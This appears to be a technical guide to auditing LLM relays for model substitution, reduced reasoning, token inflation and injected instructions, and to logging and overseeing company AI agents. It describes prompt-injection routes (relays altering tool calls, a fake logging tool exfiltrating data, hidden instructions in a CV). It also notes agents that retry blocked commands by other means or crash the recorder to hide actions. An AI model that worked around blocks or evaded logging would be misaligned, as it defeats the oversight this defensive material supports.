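In October 2026, Wu, Zhao and colleagues tested 20 relays that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both (*What the Middleman Delivers*, 2026). Ten charged less than the official price, and the other ten charged the same or more. All 20 had English-language sites and accepted a card or PayPal.

The researchers began with 96 questions about recent events, difficult facts and tasks at the edge of the models' abilities. For each advertised model, they selected 25 questions that it usually answered correctly but that at least two of three cheaper models usually got wrong. They asked the relay and the official endpoint each question five times, collecting up to 125 answers from each.

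One cheap relay, which the paper calls R01, answered 0.704 of the Claude Opus 5 questions correctly, against 0.992 for the official endpoint:

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay R01 | 88 | 37 | 125 |
| Official endpoint | 124 | 1 | 125 |

The accuracy gap is 0.992 − 0.704 = 0.288. If both endpoints were equally accurate, the 38 wrong answers should split roughly evenly between them, but 37 came from the relay. By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven less than once in a billion times.

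That figure treats all 125 answers as independent, but a model that gets a question wrong once will probably get it wrong again. Wu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, keeping each question's answers together. This gave a 95% interval of 0.13 to 0.46 for the gap, so R01's answers were almost certainly worse on questions of this kind.

The gap does not show why they were worse, because a hidden instruction can lower a model's score as much as a substitution can. In an early trial, the official Claude Opus 5 answered 20 of 40 questions correctly, but only 6 when told to refuse if it didn't know. The researchers therefore labelled R01's result a "confirmed behavioral inconsistency" and did not name a substitute.

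The researchers flagged 7 of the 10 cheap relays and 2 of the 10 others for at least one model. If price made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time (p = 0.07). They had also added relays to the study after seeing early results from a few cheap ones. The link between price and quality is therefore plausible but unproven, and a customer who pays full price still has reason to test.

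When the researchers retested 35 pairs of relay and model 11 to 18 days later, seven changed label: five lost their flag and two gained one. Most of the lost flags involved small gaps, which chance could explain. But one full-price relay went from slightly better than the official GPT-6 Astra to 0.248 worse. According to some of its new answers, the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, while other answers to the same question were correct. Part of its traffic may have been going to an older model.

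### How a partial substitution can pass

A relay can save money by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. To see whether their test could detect this, Wu and colleagues mixed official answers with answers from cheaper models and ran 1,000 simulations of each mixture. The table shows how often the test flagged each mixture.

| Advertised model | Substitute | 10% replaced | 25% replaced | 50% replaced | All replaced |
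|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Luna | 2.1% | 54.2% | 99.5% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 4.0% | 77.7% | 100% |

GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper relative of GPT-6 Astra, has a later knowledge cutoff, so questions about recent events do not distinguish the two. A relay could replace a quarter of Astra's answers with Luna's and pass this test 96% of the time. Detection rates in practice may be even lower, because the researchers chose the questions using answers from the same cheaper models.

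When Luna replaced Astra completely, the accuracy gap was usually 0.20 or less, so replacing a quarter of the answers would cut accuracy by about 0.05 at most, or six answers in 125. A customer would need about 320 independent answers from each endpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.97 to 0.92. These should come from new questions, because repeating the same 25 adds much less information.

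### What zero findings in 3,332 replies can show

Wu and colleagues also sent harmless coding and setup requests and searched the replies for added commands, software or web addresses. Automatic filters flagged 91 relay replies, but the researchers judged them all harmless. Across both rounds, they found no confirmed injections in 3,332 replies.

Zero findings do not mean a zero rate. If each reply independently has a probability p of containing an injection, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^3332. The highest p that would still leave a 5% chance of finding none is:

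p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3332) ≈ 0.0009, or 0.09%

This upper limit also assumes that the reviewers would have recognised every injection. It treats replies as independent too, which is doubtful because whether a reply contains an injection depends largely on who runs the relay. Counting relays instead of replies gives a much weaker limit, since even if none of 20 randomly chosen relays is malicious, the same calculation shows only that at most 14% of all relays are.

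The result is compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding that 9 of 428 relays (2.1%) altered tool calls. At that rate, a random group of 20 relays would contain no malicious ones about 65% of the time.

The two studies still should not be pooled into a single rate because they counted different things. Liu and colleagues counted relays, most of them free and from Chinese-language communities, while Wu and colleagues counted replies from paid services with English-language sites. The earlier study ran an agent that executed commands and handled credentials. The later one sent separate requests without secrets and executed nothing, so it gave a malicious relay less reason to act and could not have triggered attacks that depend on conditions such as automatic approval.

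### Forbidden tool calls and extra tokens

Some of the problems Wu and colleagues found can be detected without an accuracy test. In some requests, they declared a dummy tool and told the model not to use it. Four relays still returned calls to it, 30 in total, 24 of them from one relay. The official endpoints returned none, and the relays returned none in the second round. A customer can find such a call in its own log because the request contains the ban. But the call could come from the relay, another intermediary, or a fault in translating between two providers' formats.

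Comparing token counts is another easy check. Five relays reported about 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens than the official endpoint did for identical requests. For one GPT-6 Astra question, the official count was 36 tokens, and three relays reported 4,416 to 4,418. Those relays may have added hidden instructions of about 4,380 tokens or inflated the count, but an auditor can't tell which from the reply alone.

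A bill that matches the listed prices can still include surplus tokens. At the six relays where the researchers could check, the cost of the reported tokens matched the fall in their account balance to the cent. One of the six, R11, was also among the five with large surpluses, so its customers were paying for the extra tokens. Cached input, which is cheaper and seems to have been mostly this surplus, made up about 29% of R11's charge for GPT-6 Astra. In an agent session with long requests, a surplus of this size would be a smaller share of the bill.

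### Knowledge questions

Wu and colleagues' accuracy test builds on the method in *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which checks whether a relay gives the same answers as the official model, including the wrong ones. When asked for an obscure number, a model may give the same wrong figure every time, while other models give different ones.

The method asks the official model to propose obscure facts, then keeps the questions that it answers consistently under different settings. It measures how often the official endpoint disagrees with its own stored answers and takes a cautious upper estimate of that rate. It flags a relay that disagrees significantly more often than that estimate. In one comparison of four models, each repeated its own stored answers 84% to 93% of the time, while the other models matched them 44% to 79% of the time.

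Fang and colleagues tested the method on 16 models. It detected all 155 substitutions by a model in the same or a lower price band and raised no false alarms in 16 tests of the genuine model. It also flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six commercial platforms. A test of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67. The customer can keep generating new questions, which makes it harder for a relay to recognise them.

### Comparing the spread of answers

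Models also differ in how they answer when asked to choose at random. Asked many times to pick a colour, one model may nearly always choose blue while another varies more. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) based a test on this difference in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, using five such questions, each asked 50 times.

Suppose the official endpoint answers one question 1,000 times, with 700 blue, 200 green and 100 red, and the relay answers it 50 times, with 20 blue, 20 green and 10 red. If both endpoints had the same answer probabilities, the expected counts for the relay, based on the combined totals, would be about 34 blue, 10 green and 5 red. A chi-squared test squares the difference between each actual and expected count, divides it by the expected count, and adds up the results. The total over both endpoints is 19.9. If the probabilities were the same, a total at least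 that large would occur by chance about once in 20,000 tests. The method then combines the results of all five questions.

The method separated all 16 models from one another, including close relatives, although the evidence was weaker for a few pairs. The researchers calculated costs for four models, for which the 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048. The official replies cost up to $0.96, but the customer can reuse them.

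The test can also flag harmless changes. When Miao and colleagues kept the same model but changed its instructions or settings, some minor changes, such as a neutral system instruction, were often flagged, and larger ones made GPT-6 Sol fail every time. A relay that adds a hidden instruction could therefore fail the test while serving the genuine model. The customer may still object to the hidden instruction, but it is not model substitution.

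### Fingerprints and shadow APIs

Fingerprinting tests compare a relay's replies with a library of known models to find the closest match. They can suggest which model is answering only if that model is in the library.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", relays that sell model access in restricted regions without disclosing where their replies come from. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. They then tested 24 endpoints at three of the services. Eleven (45.83%) failed the fingerprint test, and three more differed substantially from the official model.

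On a set of medical exam questions, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82%, but the versions sold by the three services scored about 37%. Researchers who used one of these services might publish results for a model they had never tested.

A low score doesn't identify the model that produced the replies. Zhang and colleagues treat an endpoint as a likely substitution only when its fingerprint matches that of a specific other model, and they regard even that match as supporting evidence, not proof. Fingerprints can also be forged. Wu and colleagues cite research in which a weaker model was trained to imitate a stronger model's fingerprint.

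### Testing the reasoning effort

A relay can also serve the right model but make it reason less than the customer paid for. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) presents a test for this that needs no official endpoint. The customer sends the same problem once at high effort and once at low effort, in random order. If the relay treats both requests alike, each is equally likely to get the better answer.

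The test measures the evidence as the winnings of a gambler who starts with one unit and bets on the high-effort answer, spreading the money evenly over all stake sizes from zero to everything. After s wins and no losses, the winnings are:

(2^(s+1) − 1) / (s + 1)

The test certifies the relay once the winnings reach 20, because a relay that ignores the effort setting has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching that total. Seven straight wins are enough, since six bring the winnings to 18.1 and seven bring them to 31.9.

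The test works for 20 of the 27 models the researchers tried, but not for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Even at low effort, those models reason as much as a hard problem needs, so the two answers rarely differ. Six of seven commercial relays failed the test for at least one model. Nine of the 20 failures looked like reduced effort. In the other 11, the relay appeared to use more effort than the customer had requested, which can raise the bill.

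A failure is weaker evidence than a pass, because the 5% limit applies only to the chance of passing a dishonest relay. One relay failed even though GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.90 there at high effort and 0.72 at low effort, close to the 0.95 and 0.67 the researchers measured on a channel they trusted. An honest relay could get the same result if the test ran out of questions before it had enough evidence.

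### When the provider is the suspect

Most of these tests use the official endpoint as the reference, so they cannot detect substitution by the provider itself. For models with published weights, a customer can run its own copy as the reference instead. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026) use such a copy in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* to look for versions that have been retrained or quantised (stored with less precise numbers to save money).

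Subtle substitutions of this kind are hard to detect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) concluded that software tests alone are "fundamentally unreliable". Tests of the output text need many requests and miss small changes, while tests of the model's word probabilities fail because those probabilities vary from run to run even when the model is unchanged. The better results from 2026 mostly concern swaps between different models, which are probably easier to detect. For closed models, customers can use the effort test or compare the service with their own older records.

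### A testing routine

A customer that depends on a relay can combine the cheaper tests.

1. Write down the questions, settings, scoring rules and threshold for a flag before seeing any replies. Include questions that the advertised model answers correctly and its cheaper relatives get wrong.
2. Run the tests in a sandbox that contains no real credentials. Put a planted credential in a file the agent reads.
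3. Send each question to the relay and the official endpoint on the same day, with the same settings and in random order. The official service may itself change between dates.
4. Test the official endpoint against itself, to learn how often the method raises a false alarm.
5. Mix the tests with ordinary work and continue well past 50 requests, since a relay may behave differently with new accounts or obvious tests.
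6. Compare the input token counts for identical requests, and check the charges against the account balance.
7. Forbid tool calls in some requests and search the replies for them.
8. Save every raw request and reply, including errors and refusals, then repeat the whole test about two weeks later with new official replies.

The customer should also compare accuracy with refusals and failed connections left out. At one relay in Wu and colleagues' study, 29 of 135 replies refused harmless questions, and the accuracy gap disappeared when those replies were excluded. The gap therefore more likely came from a different refusal policy than from a weaker model.

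### Acting on a flag

If a statistical test flags a relay, the customer should repeat the test before accusing anyone. With a 5% threshold, a customer that tests an honest relay every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95^12). The customer should respond faster to direct evidence of theft or tampering.

| Finding | What it supports | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Someone uses the planted credential | A party on the route, or someone who obtained its data, copied the credential | Stop using the relay and revoke every real credential that passed through it |
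| A tool call runs an attacker's command | Someone altered the reply or misled the model | Stop the agent, preserve the records and investigate the affected machines |
| A reply contains a forbidden tool call | The service did not follow the request | Block such calls in the agent program and ask the relay to explain |
| The relay reports extra input tokens | Hidden instructions or inflated counts | Calculate the cost and ask what the relay adds |
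| Accuracy is lower in one test | A difference that may be due to chance | Repeat the same test with new official replies |
| Accuracy is lower in repeated tests | The service differs from the official one | Move important work elsewhere and ask for a refund |
| The tests find no difference | No large difference on these questions | Continue to test, and keep the limits on what the agent may do |

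A relay that passes the tests can change its behaviour the next day, so passing does not justify letting an agent run commands through it without approval. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* argues that detection alone cannot solve the problem, because a relay is positioned to read prompts and credentials and rewrite replies. Where the official endpoint is available and affordable, using it directly avoids the relay.

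A customer who complains should describe the result as a difference from the official service and not name a substitute model. The complaint should include the questions, both sets of replies, the dates and the settings, so that the relay or an outside expert can repeat the test.

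## Using the record for oversight within a company

A company that connects its agents directly to the provider avoids relays, but it still needs to know which agents are running, who is responsible for them and whether they follow its rules. It can learn this from the client-side record only if the record covers nearly all the traffic and the company protects the gateway that collects the record.

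### Listing the agents

A company can build a list of its agents from a gateway log by grouping requests by credential, agent program and a fingerprint of the system instructions and tool definitions. Two jobs that share a credential but have different instructions then appear as separate agents. The fingerprint should leave out text that changes every session, such as the date, or each session will look like a new agent.

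Each entry in the list of agents needs to name the agent's owner, its purpose and the systems it may change. If a fingerprint appears that nobody has claimed, someone should find out who started that agent. GitLab provides a ready-made list for its own agents. A group's owner can also lock storage on so that no project can switch it off.

### Attributing an action to a person

Agents often act with access tokens that carry a user's identity. Auth0's *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation* explains that the agent's actions can then look like the user's own in ordinary audit logs. For example, if a sales manager asks an agent to summarise customer data in Salesforce, the manager may appear in Salesforce's log as the person who opened the records.

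Auth0 sells sign-in systems, but its main remedy works with any vendor's products. A company gives each agent run an identifier and passes it to every system that can store it. An investigator can then follow that identifier from the manager's request to the access token, the completion and the download. The record should also have separate fields for the person who started the run, the account the agent used and anyone who approved the action. Searches still need care because, when a GitLab session uses a person's own token, GitLab lists that person as the author and omits the separate fields for the human user.

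For sensitive actions, the sign-in system can record the user's approval. In a method Auth0 describes, the agent asks for permission to export a customer list, and the user receives a notification on their phone. The agent gets the token for the export only if the user approves. This is better evidence than a click inside the agent program, because a separate system records the decision. But a person who receives 50 of these notifications a day may stop reading them, so the company should reserve them for actions such as sending money, changing permissions and deleting files.

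### Reviewing samples and raising alerts

Nobody can read every session at a large company. Suppose agents run 10,000 sessions a day and 1% of them break a rule. A reviewer who reads 50 random sessions has about a 40% chance of seeing a violation (1 − 0.99^50). To have a 95% chance, the reviewer must read 299 sessions, which takes about 25 hours at five minutes each.

Random samples are therefore better for learning how agents usually behave than for catching rare, serious mistakes. To find those mistakes, reviewers should also choose sessions in which an agent changed production data, sent something outside the company or tried a forbidden command. They still need the random sample, because if they read only sessions chosen this way, they would never see mistakes in the others.

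Automatic rules can check every tool call, but even a small error rate creates a lot of work. If 1,000 developers' agents each make 400 tool calls a day, a rule that wrongly flags one call in 1,000 raises 400 false alarms a day. Narrow rules raise fewer false alarms, so a company might start with deletions in production, credentials that appear on an unfamiliar network, and tools not on an agent's approved list.

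### Recording and blocking

An alert usually arrives after the command has run, so to prevent damage the company needs a control, separate from the record, that can refuse the command.

| | Recording | Blocking |
|---|---|---|
| What it adds | Evidence of what happened, including events that nobody expected | A chance to stop a harmful command |
| What it cannot do | Prevent anything | Stop commands that its rules don't cover |
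| Main risk | A large store of secrets and private text | Interrupted work, which encourages staff to look for ways around it |
| Cost of a bad rule | Low, since the company can correct the rule and search again | A failed job, or damage that the rule should have prevented |

The policy gate that Liu and colleagues tested wrongly blocked 1% of harmless commands. At that rate, an agent that issues 400 harmless commands a day would have four of them blocked. A company can estimate how often a proposed rule would do this by running it against old records and counting the legitimate commands it would have stopped.

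The recorder and the blocker should be separate programs, so that a faulty rule does not also destroy the evidence. The blocker should log each refused command and the rule that blocked it. The refusal goes back to the model as a tool result, so the gateway's log will usually show how the agent responded. For example, an agent that can't delete a folder with one command may try another.

Blocking controls can also fail without anyone noticing. In Claude Code, a hook stops a command only if it returns a particular exit code or an explicit refusal. A mistyped path in the settings file silently disables the hook, according to Anthropic documentation that Crosley quotes. The company should regularly have an agent attempt a harmless but forbidden command and check that the hook stops it.

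### Measuring coverage against the bill

To find out how much traffic the record misses, the company can compare its token counts with the provider's bill. If the bill for a period shows 3.14 million input tokens and the log shows 2.90 million, the unexplained share is:

(3.14 − 2.90) / 3.14 ≈ 7.6%

The log's total and the provider's total must cover the same hours in the same time zone. The log's total should come from the `usage` field in each reply. The provider supplies those counts too, so the comparison tests whether the log is complete but can't test whether the provider counts honestly. A relay, for example, may inflate both figures.

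The 240,000 missing tokens could have several causes at once. The last column gives an invented breakdown.

| Cause | How to check it | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cached input | Add the cached tokens, which Anthropic reports in separate fields from other input | 90,000 |
| Retries | Find requests in the log that have no reply, and so no token count | 27,000 |
| Hosted agents | Look up the provider's usage figures for agents that run on its servers | 61,000 |
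| Staff who bypass the gateway | Look for use of keys that the gateway doesn't hold, and for direct connections in the firewall's log | 40,000 |
| A leaked key | Look for use of the gateway's own key at times when the gateway sent nothing | 22,000 |

The leaked key accounts for only 0.7% of the bill, so a company that ignores gaps below 5% would miss the most serious problem in the table. It is safer to compare the figures for each key, model and hour, as far as the provider's usage reports allow. Errors in a grand total can also cancel out. If the log counts some retries twice, the extra tokens may offset missing ones.

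Leaks are much easier to find when each key has a single purpose. If only the gateway uses a key, everything in the provider's figures for that key should also appear in the gateway's log, apart from failed connections and small timing differences.

The bill does not include work that somebody else pays for. If an employee uses a personal account, or a provider the company has no contract with, that use appears in neither total. Firewall logs may show connections to that provider from the office network, but not from the employee's own phone.

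### When the recorder fails

If the log server fails, the company can stop its agents or let them continue unrecorded. Stopping them ensures that no action goes unrecorded, but it also means that one full disk can halt every developer's work, and that an attacker who can crash the log server can halt it on purpose.

Letting the agents continue when the recorder fails keeps the business running, which matters if an agent is helping to restore a broken service. But it also gives anyone who wants to hide an action a reason to crash the recorder first, and that could include an agent with enough access.

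The choice can depend on what the agent is able to do.

| Work | When the recorder fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Payments, deletions in production, messages to customers | Stop | Mistakes are hard to reverse, and people outside the company may want evidence |
| Coding on a copy of the project, with no access to production | Continue, and store the records locally for a limited time | A person can review the code before anyone uses it |
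| Restoring a failed service | Continue, with a person watching and taking notes | A delay could do more harm than the missing record |

Temporary storage avoids many of these stoppages. By the earlier storage estimates, a 40-turn session produces about 17.4 MB of requests and raw replies. If 1,000 developers each run ten such sessions in an eight-hour day, the gateway records about 22 GB an hour. A 100 GB disk on the gateway could hold more than four hours of records while the log server is down. Agents with risky permissions should stop once the disk is full.

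If the gateway fails, the agents stop unless they have another route to the provider. Some companies may want an emergency route, but it should have its own key and an expiry time, or people may keep using it after the gateway recovers. The company should log when each gap in the record began and ended and who allowed work to continue. It can then try to fill the gap by exporting the provider's records before they expire.

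### The gateway as a target

LiteLLM, the gateway software attacked in March 2026, connects to more than 100 model providers and stores the keys for them, so an attacker who takes it over gets the keys as well as the traffic. It had several serious security problems that year.

On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that the added code searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, then sent them to an address that looked like LiteLLM's own. The maintainers believe the attackers gained access using credentials stolen through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used when building its software.

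A mistake in the malicious code helped expose it. The code kept starting new copies of itself until it crashed a machine at FutureSearch, according to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) records that the company was the first to report the attack to PyPI.

Accounts differ on how long the malicious packages were available. LiteLLM says they were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. Integrity360 reports that FutureSearch discovered the attack at 11:48, after that period would have ended, and that PyPI imposed its quarantine at 13:38, about three hours after the first release. A company checking its own systems should use the longer window in LiteLLM's advice, which treats installations up to 16:00 as suspect.

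LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the whole gateway, was unaffected because it pinned its components to specific versions. The maintainers removed the malicious packages, rebuilt their release process and published a clean version, 1.83.0, on 30 March. They also began to sign their Docker images. Affected companies still had to replace every secret on the machine, because these steps did not make stolen credentials safe again. A firewall that let the gateway connect only to approved addresses could have stopped the stolen data from leaving.

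Companies that installed the clean version still had to fix other flaws. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026), The Hacker News (2026) and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-388* (2026) describe three ways to break into the gateway, and OSV's *CVE-2026-84377* (2026) describes a way to steal its keys.

| Flaw | Who could exploit it | What it exposed | Release with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-42208 | Anyone who could reach the gateway | The gateway's database and the credentials it managed | 1.83.7 |
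| A chain of three flaws, starting with CVE-2026-47101 | Anyone with an ordinary account | The whole server, including keys, prompts and replies | 1.83.14-stable |
| CVE-2026-49468 | Anyone who could reach the gateway, under certain conditions | Management functions | 1.84.0 |
| CVE-2026-84377 | Anyone with an account | Provider keys and other secrets | 1.96.2, and updates to eight older release lines |

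A request to LiteLLM can include settings that change where the gateway forwards it. The gateway was supposed to reject such settings from ordinary users, but because of CVE-2026-84377 it missed some, including some inside other fields. A user could therefore name their own server as the destination, and the gateway would send the request there with the company's provider key attached. An agent with a gateway credential could have done the same.

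The official severity score is 6.5 out of 10 ("medium"), which seems low for a company that depends on the gateway's log, because anyone with the key can send requests directly to the provider, and these appear on the company's bill but not in its log. Crosley notes that one suggested workaround, turning off a setting that lets users supply their own credentials, is not enough, because the setting is off by default and the flaw is in the check that remains. Upgrading fixes the flaw. None of the eleven LiteLLM advisories that a Python security database added on 1 October covers version 1.97.0 or later. If someone untrusted had an account on an affected version, the company should also replace its provider keys.

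These flaws can let an attacker alter the evidence as well as read it. Rapid7 warns that an attacker using CVE-2026-42208 might be able to change the gateway's database. If the only copy of the traffic is in that database, investigators can no longer rely on that copy. Keeping another copy on a separate log server that rejects edits avoids this problem.

### Legal duties to keep logs

The EU AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. An ordinary coding agent is unlikely to be one. The Act defines a "provider" as the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, which may not be the company that runs the underlying model.

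| Article | Who it applies to | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Designers of high-risk systems | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | The company that develops or sells the system | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | The company that uses the system | Monitor the system, and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |

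These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The stated reasons are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company that relies on the exemption could use its record to show when it changed the model, tools or system instructions.

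*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires systems to record "events (logs)" but does not mention prompts or completions. The events must help to identify risks, follow the system after its sale and monitor its use. The article lists specific items to record only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, and these include the input data that led to a match.

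For other systems, the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record, according to appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*. A European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, may fill this gap. It was still a draft open for comment in 2026, with publication planned for May 2027. VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging* reports that under the draft, companies would use risk management to choose which events to record, so the records may still differ between systems.

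*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient when people and AI share the work, because many failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. This is one reading of Article 12, not an established rule. Still, a bare list of events could easily miss a risk. If an applicant hides an instruction to the model in a CV, an entry that reads "candidate ranked" will not reveal it. A company that uses AI to rank applicants therefore has good reason to keep the content of its exchanges with the model, even though the Act does not explicitly require it.

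Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a company must keep a high-risk system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them. The duty therefore does not cover the model provider's internal log. The company does control a gateway log, but whether the high-risk system "generates" that log may depend on whether the gateway is part of the system. The cautious course is to keep the log for six months, subject to data protection law. Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default, which would be too soon if they counted as such logs. Employers must also tell workers before using a high-risk system at work.

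### Rules for US brokers

FINRA regulates brokerage firms in the United States. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) notes that its existing rules on supervision and recordkeeping can apply when firms use generative AI. The report also suggests that firms consider how to track AI agents' actions and decisions.

FINRA says firms "may want to consider" monitoring that "may include storing prompt and output logs", along with tracking which model version they used and when. Archive Intel's *What FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Means for AI and Recordkeeping* concludes that this is not a recordkeeping requirement. Archive Intel sells archiving services, so it had little commercial reason to understate the duty.

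Conversations with investors are different because a broker's duty to keep a message depends more on who receives it than on whether an AI wrote it. The same article quotes FINRA as expecting firms to retain chatbot sessions with investors in line with securities law, so a firm may have to keep both the questions and the replies.

FINRA surveyed firms on their use of generative AI and found that the most common use is summarising and extracting information. Its section on the technology gives no figure for how many firms keep prompt logs. FINRA's report for 2027 also covers AI agents, according to Almazora (2026) in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, so brokers may find newer guidance there.

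### Answering an auditor

An auditor will want both the log and evidence that someone used it. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, warns that companies often offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It recommends naming the reviewer and documenting what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention and where problems are escalated. The company should also record what happened when a system behaved abnormally.

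For a chosen week, the company should be able to give an auditor its list of agents, the sessions that reviewers read and what the reviewers did about each alert. It should also provide the comparison with the provider's bill and a list of recorder failures, which show the auditor what traffic the reviewers could not have checked. The auditor can then pick an action recorded in another system, such as a payment or the deletion of a database, and ask the company to trace it back to the completion and the person responsible. This is a harder test than reading sessions the company selected, because it can expose actions that never reached the log.

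## Limiting the harm to privacy

An auditor needs detailed records to trace a payment or a deletion back to a completion, but that detail can harm the people whose words and data the records contain.

### What a full record contains

A coding agent's requests can include source code, configuration files with passwords and keys, and the output of every command it has run so far. A customer service agent's requests can include customers' names, addresses and complaints. Employees also type remarks they would never send to a manager. A manager could use the records to measure how often each employee sounds frustrated, much as the developer in the Claude Code dispute did with saved prompts.

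Much of the text in these records comes from people who never agreed to be recorded. If an agent summarises an inbox, the record contains the words of everyone who wrote to its owner, and perhaps what they wrote about others.

The provider usually has much of this data, at least for a few weeks, so the client-side record is a second copy that thieves can steal, courts can demand and curious staff can search. Sensitive data is harder to remove from the record because later requests repeat the content of earlier ones. A password that first appears in the fourth request of a 40-request session is in 37 requests by the end.

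An attacker can also offer the agent a false logging tool that induces it to send the attacker a copy of its work, as Hu, Fan and colleagues (2026) showed in *Log-To-Leak*. The attack changed the share of completed tasks by less than seven percentage points in 16 of 18 combinations of model and service, so users had little reason to suspect anything. A gateway records traffic without the agent's help, so a company that has one can treat any logging tool it did not install as suspect.

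### Four ways to store the record

A company can keep everything, or keep only metadata such as times, accounts, tool names and token counts. It can also remove secrets before storage, or encrypt the content and decrypt it only to investigate an incident. Each choice affects what investigators can find out later.

| Later question | Keep everything | Metadata only | Secrets removed | Content encrypted, metadata readable |
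|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the log match the bill? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Which account made this request? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What command did the model call for? | Yes | No, only which tool | Usually | Yes, once opened |
| Did text in a file mislead the agent? | Yes | No | Usually | Yes, once opened |
| Whose data did the agent send out? | Yes | No | Often not | Yes, once opened |
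| Does the completion match the provider's copy exactly? | Yes | Only with a saved hash | Not where the text changed | Yes, once opened |
| Did any agent break a rule written last week? | Yes | Only a rule about times, tools or amounts | Usually | Only if someone opens many sessions |

Encrypting the content and leaving the metadata readable seems the best choice for most companies, because it loses little that an investigator needs. It makes daily review harder, but the gateway can run its automatic rules before it encrypts each exchange, and reviewers can decrypt a small random sample.

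Removing secrets works best before the request leaves the machine. KeyClaw, an open-source proxy, replaces each password or key it finds with a placeholder and stores the original in an encrypted file. When a reply contains the placeholder, KeyClaw puts the real value back, so the agent's commands still work. The provider and any company gateway further along the route receive only the placeholder, so their copies match. If the company instead removes secrets only from its stored copy, that copy no longer matches the provider's, and a signature on the original text won't verify against it.

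No filter finds every secret, and KeyClaw's documentation lists perfect detection as a non-goal. The tool looks for known formats and random-looking text, but by default its check for random-looking text skips anything under 20 characters, so a short password could get through. The placeholders in the documentation's example include the first five characters of each secret. By default, the vault's key is stored next to the vault on the same disk, so a thief who copies both can open the vault.

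Personal data is harder to recognise than a key because it has no fixed format. LocalAI uses a trained model to find it, and can mask it or block the whole request. Such a model might miss an unusual name or mask a harmless word that an investigator later needs. Before relying on a filter, a company can test it on invented sessions that contain known personal data.

### Why hashing does not make data anonymous

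Some systems replace a customer's number with its hash, on the theory that nobody can reverse a hash. An attacker doesn't need to reverse it. A nine-digit number, such as a US Social Security number, has only a billion possible values:

10^9 possible numbers ÷ 10^9 hashes per second = 1 second

A machine that computes a billion hashes a second can hash every possible nine-digit number in one second and find the one that matches a recorded hash. Names, phone numbers and email addresses are open to the same attack, because an attacker can obtain or generate lists of them.

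Adding a secret random value before hashing prevents this. A 128-bit value has about 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities, and the same machine would need about 10^22 years to try them all for a single customer number. The usual way to combine the secret with the data is HMAC. The secret has to be stored where the attacker can't reach it, because anyone who has it can again test every number in about a second.

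Using one secret for the whole log gives each customer the same code every time, so investigators can find every session that mentions a given customer. The repeated code also lets anyone with the log follow that customer from session to session, and the surrounding text may reveal who the customer is. Using a new random value for each entry prevents this linking but makes searching harder.

The same weakness affects redacted records. Suppose the recorder removes a customer's nine-digit number from an 80 KB request but keeps the SHA-256 hash of the original. Someone with the redacted text can insert each possible number and check whether the resulting hash matches. SHA-256 processes data in 64-byte blocks, so an 80 KB request has 1,250 blocks and takes about 1,250 times as long to hash as a single number. Trying all billion possibilities would still take only about 21 minutes. A company that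 removes data should therefore protect the hash of the original with a secret value.

### Deleting a record without breaking the chain

Erasing one record from a hash chain makes a later check fail. A company can avoid this by encrypting each record before adding it to the chain:

c_i = record i, encrypted with its own key k_i

h_i = SHA-256(h_(i−1) followed by c_i)

The earlier example had three commands, `pytest test_dates.py`, `git push origin main` and `git status`. To erase the second, the company destroys its key, k_2. Nobody can then read that command, but the other two remain readable because their records have their own keys. The encrypted text c_2 stays in place, so the checks on h_2 and h_3 still pass, and so does any comparison with a hash that an auditor already holds.

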